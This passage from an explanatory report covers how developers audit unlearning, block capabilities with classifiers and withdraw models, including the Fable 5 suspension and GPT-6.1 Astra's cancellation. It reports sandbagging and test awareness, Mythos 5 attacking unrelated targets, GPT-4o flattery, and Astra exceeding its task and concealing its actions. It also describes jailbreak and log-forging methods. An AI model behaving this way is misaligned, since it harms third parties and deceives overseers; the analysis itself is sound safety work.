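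The auditor could ask for a training log as well. One existing scheme, called proof of learning, records the weights at regular points, the batches used between them and the settings. The auditor repeats a step from the log and checks that

distance between the recorded weights and the recomputed weights ≤ ε

The tolerance ε allows for differences in how chips round numbers. The scheme works well against someone who has stolen a finished model and claims to have trained it, because inventing a whole plausible training history is very hard. But a developer who wants to fake a deletion already has the true history, and only has to change the steps that used the deleted data, replacing that data with other examples that produce nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The altered log passes the check even though the model has not changed.

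They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights, and that an outsider has to check that the developer carried it out. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also finds that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit. It proposes a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are independent of the information it was meant to lose. Such a test is easier to run, but outputs can be misleading, as they were for Lee and colleagues' bilingual model.

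Thudi and colleagues were writing about data, and their argument applies differently to skills. Someone who wants a medical record deleted cares how the developer obtained the weights, while someone worried about pathogens cares only what the weights can do. Whether a model has a skill depends on its weights alone, since identical weights can do the same things whatever their histories. But nobody can measure a skill completely, so a trustworthy record of how the weights were produced still helps. It gives the auditor a reason, separate from any test, to expect that the model lacks the skill.

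### What records and cryptographic proofs would add

Forging is harder than Thudi and colleagues' argument suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) tested existing forging methods and found that they leave traces. When the forger replaces a whole batch, the recomputed weights usually differ from the recorded ones by several orders of magnitude more than ordinary rounding would explain. When the forger replaces only one example in a batch, the results are less consistent, and the error is sometimes close to normal. An auditor looking for a few documents in an enormous dataset could therefore miss the forgery.

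Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how common suitable substitutes are. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the model, the volume of possible examples that match a given update to within ε is at most proportional to

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values that describe an example, and r is the number of directions in which changing the example hardly affects the update. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 20, the expression is 10^−20. A developer would almost never find a substitute by chance and would have to construct one. Dixit and colleagues expect constructed examples to look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. But to run those tests, the auditor would need access to the training data, which companies guard closely.

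A zero-knowledge proof could reduce that problem. It is a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation was correct without revealing the inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to unlearning and adds defences against two known ways of faking it. With such a proof, the company could show that it had trained on an approved dataset, or run a particular edit, while keeping the data and weights secret.

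Even a flawless proof that the company had applied RMU, or had left 500 papers out of the training data, wouldn't show that the skill was gone. Records are most useful when a developer claims to have retrained on filtered data, because its main evidence is what it left out of the training data. The auditor still has to judge the filter and test the model, in case it inferred the dangerous parts from the remaining data.

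### When a model recognises the test

All the tests so far assume that a model does as well as it can, but a model that recognises a test might not. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave.

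A blog post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures Anthropic obtained by reading the model's internal activity during behavioural tests. In 43 per cent of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

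In a test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attacked real people and organisations that had nothing to do with its task. Newer models behaved better in follow-up experiments, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even when a model reasons that its targets aren't real.

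These findings apply only partly to the company's problem. Alignment tests look at how a model tends to behave, and a model that recognises one may choose to behave well. Recognising a capability test doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, and it makes the result misleading only if the model then deliberately underperforms. The 96 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how far, if at all, a model's biology score would understate what it knows.

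However, a model may be able to hold back, which is the sandbagging described earlier. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI research by the law firm CMS, AISI had found by December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Models have improved a great deal since then. In December 2025, AISI also published a comparison of ten ways to detect underperformance.

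Fine-tuning also helps, because it rewards the model for correct answers, which counters any tendency to hide them. Reading the model's written reasoning for signs of holding back is becoming less useful. AISI found in its December report that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening faster than they expected.

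This is a problem even if the model has no aims of its own, because a company that could lose its product has a motive to train the model to fail anything that resembles a well-known test. Auditors should therefore ask questions that the company has never seen, such as the 122 that Li and colleagues considered too sensitive to publish.

### Who can test, and with what access

Each test requires a different kind of access, and a developer can withhold most of it.

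| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Question set | Permission to send prompts, and preferably the probabilities of the answers |
| Expert red-teaming | The model with its tools connected and its safeguards off |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a service that trains the model on the tester's data |
| Reading activations | The weights, or software that displays the activations |
| Comparison | A second model that never learned the material |
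| Checking the procedure | Training records, and the data or a cryptographic proof about it |

When a model's safeguards are on, a failed request may show only that the safeguards work. Government institutes can sometimes test without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI tested Mythos 5 with the usual cybersecurity safeguards disabled and with internet access. These conditions made the July test realistic but also dangerous, and the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs.

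AISI then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October 1, nearly two months after reporting the incident, it was able to resume most of its work. Such a pause may delay a company that needs official confirmation before it can restore a suspended model.

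Since autumn 2026, some private evaluators have worked inside AI companies. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses leading models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreed on a scope of work with each of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

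These evaluators can see far more than they can publish. Anthropic can require redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted this evidence.

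That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, but a report on a removed capability could have the same problem. Some details should stay secret, such as a prompt that restores a dangerous capability. But if the published report left out the budget, the type of attack and the comparison model, readers couldn't check its conclusion.

People disagree about how far to trust METR. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed the ties itself. The lack of independent authority is the strongest objection in this case, because a company that expects bad results is the most likely to withdraw access. Government bodies with legal powers, such as the European Commission, are less exposed to this problem, but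 they may lack the staff or expertise to run a fine-tuning attack on a leading model.

### Who should have to prove it

Testing will often end without a clear answer, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Thudi and colleagues put it on the model's owner, who they think must supply evidence that an outsider can audit. The owner has the weights, the records and the money, and profits from keeping the model on sale. An outsider who had to prove that the capability was still there might lack the access to do so. Attackers have repeatedly recovered most of the hidden knowledge from edited models, which is another reason not to take developers at their word.

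An owner cannot prove that no possible prompt or fine-tuning attack will restore the skill, so a safety test that required this proof would amount to a permanent ban. This would be especially unfair to a developer that had retrained its model on carefully filtered data, at great expense, and could only report that every attack so far had failed. Bogen and colleagues' standard of reasonable steps avoids this problem, but it would excuse a developer whose sincere effort didn't work.

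Each side is right to reject the extreme version of the other's view, and the cost definition suggests how to divide the burden of proof. The company should have to state exactly what capability it claims to have removed, which model without that capability it is using for comparison, and up to what budget the claim holds. It should also have to show that competent testers outside its control spent that budget on fine-tuning and other attacks and failed to recover the capability. This is demanding but possible. After that, a critic who disputes the claim should have to recover the capability within the stated budget.

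This arrangement is fair to the critic only if the critic has enough access to the model. Eliciting the capability once is enough to refute the company's claim, and an outside team that can fine-tune the model might do so in an afternoon. If the company allows only prompting, the same team could work for years and find nothing, even though the capability was still fully present in the weights. A company that refuses fine-tuning access to qualified testers should therefore not be able to cite their failure as evidence that the capability is gone.

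## Blocking a capability that stays in the model, and the Claude Fable 5 suspension

Suppose the company with the biology model edits it to remove the dangerous skill, and outside testers recover the skill in an afternoon. The company doesn't have to withdraw the model yet. It can leave the skill in the weights and try to stop customers from using it. If that makes the risk tolerable, the company has remediated the model without removing the skill.

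Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, three days after the release, the US government decided that the blocking wasn't good enough.

### How a company blocks a capability

The simplest safeguard is refusal training, but users can often get around it by rewording a request, so companies also add separate safeguards outside the model.

One of these is a classifier, a smaller AI system that estimates how likely a request is to be harmful and blocks it if the estimate is too high. A classifier can also check the model's answer, since a request that looks harmless may produce a dangerous one. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers on examples of prohibited conversations about hacking and on attacks generated by its automated testing systems. An attacker then has to find wording that gets the model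 to answer without triggering the classifier.

Routing means sending a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Someone whose harmless question is flagged still gets a decent answer, so a company can flag more requests. But routing doesn't block anything the weaker model can do.

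Some customers need the blocked capability for their work. A company can check who they are and why they want it, then give them a version with some safeguards off. This is called vetted access, and it works as long as the company chooses these customers well and nobody steals their accounts.

Monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, including after the model has answered, so it can catch someone who splits an attack into pieces that each look harmless. To make this possible, Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The company acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this policy harmed its relations with customers.

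Engineers call the combination of several imperfect layers defence in depth. If three layers each catch 90 per cent of harmful requests, and their mistakes are independent, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. The mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because wording that hides an attacker's purpose from the model may also hide it from a classifier. If a request that gets past the first layer has an even chance of getting past each of the other two, one harmful request in 40 gets past all three.

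### The safety margin

A classifier has to draw a line between safe and dangerous requests, but many cybersecurity requests are not clearly either. An attacker and a defender both want to find a program's flaws, and they may ask for help in the same words. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block these ambiguous requests along with the clearly harmful ones.

They also block some requests that Anthropic thinks are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests whose risk the classifier slightly underestimates. It also limits weak jailbreaks, because a trick that makes a harmful request look only a little safer may just move it into the margin, where it is still blocked.

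To illustrate the downside, suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 200 are harmful, and the classifier scores each request between 0 and 1.

| Block everything that scores above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 80 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 198 | 2 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 60 more harmful requests and blocks 7,500 more harmless ones, or 125 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.1 stops only 18 more harmful requests and blocks another 42,000 harmless ones, or about 2,300 for each. Blocking that many harmless requests would be unreasonable if the harmful ones were for insults, but it might be justified if one of them could help start an epidemic.

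Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes an Anthropic representative as admitting that some benign requests might initially be blocked.

The average doesn't show how much the effect varied between customers. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so a biology laboratory paying for Fable 5 got most of its answers from the older model. A law firm might never have noticed the safeguards.

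### One model with two names

On June 9, Anthropic released one model as two products. It released Fable 5 to the public with all its safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that protect important software and infrastructure. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that would answer questions about biology and chemistry but still block hacking.

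Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has a misleading headline. The article correctly describes a model that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Fable 5 had every capability that Mythos 5 had, including the strongest hacking skills of any model at the time, and only the safeguards kept the public from using those skills.

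Anthropic had paid outside researchers to look for a universal jailbreak of those safeguards, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour rather than only one or a few specific behaviours, as a narrow jailbreak does. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner also sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

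The UK's AISI got further, finding a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extending it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes these details from Anthropic's technical report on the model. Anthropic's announcement says only that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. In April, AISI had needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

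Anthropic said at the launch that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. The company aimed to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it could detect and stop attackers before they did much damage.

### The bypass and the order

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had used a series of prompts to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

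The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday. It barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

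The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm's lawyers had seen no precedent for using that regulation to control access by every foreign person in the world.

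It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export controls. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

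The government could answer that users can extract a model's skills by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. Under the regulations, it is not an export to give a foreign national in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is a similarly laborious way to get something the user never received.

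In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal basis plausible on its face. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. Even then, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters were failing to stop such answers, so the legal question depends partly on how well the filters work.

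Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled the matter.

Whatever its legal merits, the order fit the problem poorly. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one, but the order restricted only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, whose cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic had already lifted for vetted users, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave those users nothing new. The order had the effect of a complete withdrawal only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality.

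### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

The day after the order, David Sacks, a White House adviser who had previously led the administration's AI policy, gave the government's side in a post on X. According to Nolan, Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks wanted Fable 5 back on the market once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as saying that the next move was Anthropic's.

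Officials told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it wouldn't describe. A source close to the company also told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection.

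These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officials may have asked for a withdrawal in the morning and set a deadline in the afternoon, and Anthropic may have asked for evidence and argued that the bypass was minor. Anthropic's response would have looked like a refusal to an official who believed there was an emergency. Anthropic's statement that evening didn't mention any earlier request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, so it neither confirmed nor denied Sacks's main claim.

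A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the bypass as isolated. Zvi replies in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, a commentary on the dispute, that Anthropic had only 90 minutes on a Friday afternoon and no details of the flaw, which made it hard to patch. Anthropic could have temporarily pulled the model, but that would have cut off an enormous number of customers based on a phone call.

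### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In a statement on the day of the order, it said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

Anthropic later tested this claim. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. All eight models it tested, including the far less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers had got into the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous skills behind it.

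Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, agreed after Anthropic showed her the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. In CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, she denied that this was a bypass of the safeguards. Anthropic had chosen to consult her, so she wasn't entirely independent, but she is a well-known security expert who has advised on international export controls.

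The government was concerned about more than the particular vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, America's adversaries could too. Sacks made a much stronger claim, quoted by Rozenshtein, that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The news site Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

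Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the code in the Amazon report was fairly harmless, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have done with the same technique. The eight other models reproduced only what the Amazon researchers had already obtained. Anthropic said the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos 5, but the government had reason to want someone other than the developer to check.

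The disagreement is about whether a breach of the outer layer, the margin, means the inner layers are weak too. If Anthropic designed the margin to give way first, a breach there is little evidence of whether the dangerous core is secure. If all the layers share the same weakness, the Amazon report was an early warning. AISI's progress before the release partly supports the second view, because it showed that skilled people could get past more than the margin on at least some tasks. But Anthropic had disclosed that progress at the launch, and the government acted only after the Amazon report.

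On the public evidence, Anthropic seems to have been right about this bypass. The government published nothing showing that anyone had obtained a capability that weaker models lacked. The government's critics could also point out that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

Zvi, who mostly sided with Anthropic, warns against assuming the company will be right next time. A developer has strong commercial reasons to call a jailbreak minor, and outsiders may have no quick way to check.

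### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic also objected to the standard it thought the government was applying, that one narrow jailbreak is enough to force a model off the market. No company can make a model immune to every jailbreak, and every safeguard in the industry has failed against some narrow ones. Anthropic argued that under this standard the government would have to halt essentially all new releases by leading developers.

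An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos. On this view, a small flaw in a model's safeguards matters more when the capabilities they block are more dangerous.

This narrows Anthropic's conclusion but doesn't fully answer it. The standard would exempt weaker models but still apply to every model at Mythos's level or above, since all of those will have narrow jailbreaks too. Other developers were about to reach that level. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term norm.

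A workable standard therefore has to consider what a jailbreak lets people do as well as whether one exists. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a scale of jailbreak severity. Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law that set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

### What the fix changed

Mythos 5 returned first, on June 26, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick as finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Those partners got the version with fewer technical safeguards, so its safety depended mostly on who was allowed to use it.

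On June 30, Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

Anthropic's technical fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, Fable 5 may give some information, but in too little detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic described no change to the model's weights, so the capability remained in Fable 5.

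The 99 per cent figure measures how well the classifier blocks one technique, and an attacker who knew about the fix would presumably try another. A 99 per cent block rate also wouldn't be enough by itself against someone who can automate many attempts, although monitoring should pick up a long run of blocked requests from one account.

The new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which is slightly odd because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the fix did little to keep this particular information from attackers. It mainly restored the safety margin around Fable 5's stronger skills and gave the government a concrete reason to lift the order.

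Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own assessment. Publicly, Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

CAISI's silence is more awkward given the Commerce Department's account of the original decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does this work. Kessler also said that other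 departments hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to.

Anthropic cites CAISI as praising even the old safeguards, while Kessler cited CAISI when defending an order that treated them as inadequate. Both accounts could be accurate, since safeguards can be extraordinarily strong compared with those on other models and still too weak for the most capable hacking model in the world. Only CAISI could confirm whether it held that view.

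*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes user complaints within days that Fable 5 was blocking basic biology questions and restricting more coding tasks. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work. It has kept the same arrangement since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was released to the public in September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

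### When blocking is enough

Anthropic could fix Fable 5 because it hosts the model. The classifiers are separate programs on Anthropic's servers, and every request has to pass through them, so a new classifier protects every user at once. Whether blocking works depends heavily on who controls the servers a model runs on, as the table shows.

| Who can run the model | Refusal training | Classifiers and routing | Monitoring and vetting |
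|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | Stops ordinary requests | Work until someone finds a bypass, which the developer can patch | Work |
| The developer, but customers can fine-tune | A customer's training may undo it | Still work | Still work |
| Someone who has stolen the weights | The thief can train it away | Gone | Gone |
| Anyone, because the weights are public | Anyone can train it away | Each user can leave them out | Gone |

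Blocking is not remediation for an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of the programs around it. Refusal training is the only blocking measure that is copied with the weights, and Łucki and colleagues undid most of it with ten harmless examples.

A company that relies on blocking also has to protect the weights for as long as they exist. Successful unlearning would at least make stolen weights less useful. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a theft of Fable 5's weights would be as dangerous as a theft of Mythos 5's.

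Distillation can spread some of the capability without a theft, and a rival could release the resulting model with no safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Fable 5 also has classifiers for distillation attempts. Blocking dangerous requests helps too, because a rival can't train on answers the model doesn't give.

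The biggest danger for a hosted model is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour at once. Whoever finds one can publish it for others to copy. A narrow jailbreak gives an attacker only one kind of behaviour until the company trains a classifier to recognise it, as Anthropic did. With a universal jailbreak, the company might have to block the entire subject until it understood the problem. If that failed, it would have to suspend the model.

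CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. The responses range from a patch or broader changes to the safeguards, to limiting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off public access. A company can use the middle options only if it has prepared them. Anthropic might have kept serving American customers in June if it had been able to check nationality, though many customers would have resented having to prove it.

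How quickly the company responds to a jailbreak matters as much as how strong its safeguards are, because it has to learn of the jailbreak and fix it before attackers can do serious damage. How much time it has depends on the capability. Someone who finds a software flaw with a model's help still has to use it against a victim, who may be able to repair the flaw or restore the system. But a person who gets a complete plan for making a dangerous pathogen still has it even if the company closes their account the next day.

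For this reason, the company with the biology model needs a wider margin than a company worried about routine hacking. It could send nearly all questions about pathogens to an older model that lacks the skill and give vetted hospitals the full version. Blocking would also have one advantage over unlearning. The outside biologists supplied the dangerous details through a search tool, which could make an edit to the weights almost useless. But the papers they found would still pass through the company's servers, where a classifier could check them together with the request and the answer.

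A classifier only checks use of the company's own model, though. The biologists could ask that model only the questions that looked harmless, take the rest to other models and put the answers together themselves. Thirty days of stored conversations might reveal a suspicious pattern in one account, but not if the biologists spread the work over several accounts or companies.

Blocking also requires ongoing work. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, so it has to keep searching for new techniques and updating its classifiers for as long as it offers Fable 5. The company with the biology model would have to do the same. If attackers ever found new techniques faster than it could block them, it would need to be able to shut the model down within hours, including for the hospitals that depended on it.

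## What withdrawal means and which copies it reaches

If the company shuts down its biology model, journalists will probably report that it has "pulled" the model. People use that word for several different actions, and thousands of people could still be using the model after some of them.

| Act | Who loses access | Who keeps it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold before release | Nobody, because no customer had it | Staff and any outside testers | Yes, by releasing the model |
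| Restrict | Everyone outside an approved group, or everyone for certain uses | The approved group and staff | Yes, within hours |
| Suspend | All customers, for a time | Staff | Yes, and it means to |
| Withdraw | All customers, indefinitely | Staff, unless the developer also stops using the model | Yes, as long as the weights exist |
| Recall | Holders of copies already supplied, if the developer can reach them | Anyone it can't reach | Yes, by supplying the copies again |
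| Destroy the weights | Everyone who relied on the destroyed copies, including staff | Anyone with another copy | Only by training the model again |

Even after a model is destroyed, a developer that still has the training data and code could train another with much the same skills, although this would cost the biology company about $324 million at the prices assumed earlier.

Developers usually keep the weights of models they no longer sell. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken withdrawal easy to reverse, but it also means they can still be stolen.

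### A rollback and a cancelled release

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and agreed with people when it shouldn't have. OpenAI first changed the instructions that accompany every conversation. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

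OpenAI withdrew one version of a model and restored an older one, so users kept ChatGPT and lost only a few days' worth of changes. This worked because the update had introduced the flattery. The biology company probably can't solve its problem this way, because earlier versions built on the same pretrained network may also have the dangerous skill.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October that customers had never used. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on September 28. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission, and had tried to hide what it had and hadn't done.

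These are faults of propensity. Any agent that can operate a user's software can also do more than the user asked and then write a false report about it, so what matters is how often it does so. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on tests of both behaviors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the predecessor earlier the same month, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the next version, partly because it overstepped its instructions. A propensity can evidently get worse from one version to the next, even while the developer is watching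 for it.

The kind of fault also affects which remedies make sense. Vetted access keeps a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it, but it does much less to protect an honest hospital whose agent alters patient records without permission and then conceals the change. Selling GPT-6.1 Astra only to trustworthy customers therefore wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem, though further training might have.

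OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), the commentator called Zvi in the account of the Fable 5 dispute, reviewed its safety documentation. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper counterpart as the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity, so it hadn't made the new model safe by limiting its capabilities. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, a milder form of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

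Fazl Barez, who led the paper on open problems in unlearning cited earlier, welcomed the cancellation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not fix the cause, and wanted independent oversight of such decisions. In the same collection, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison suits a model that has no customers yet, but once hospitals depend on a model, stopping supply can also hurt people.

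### Restricting Gemini 4 Argon

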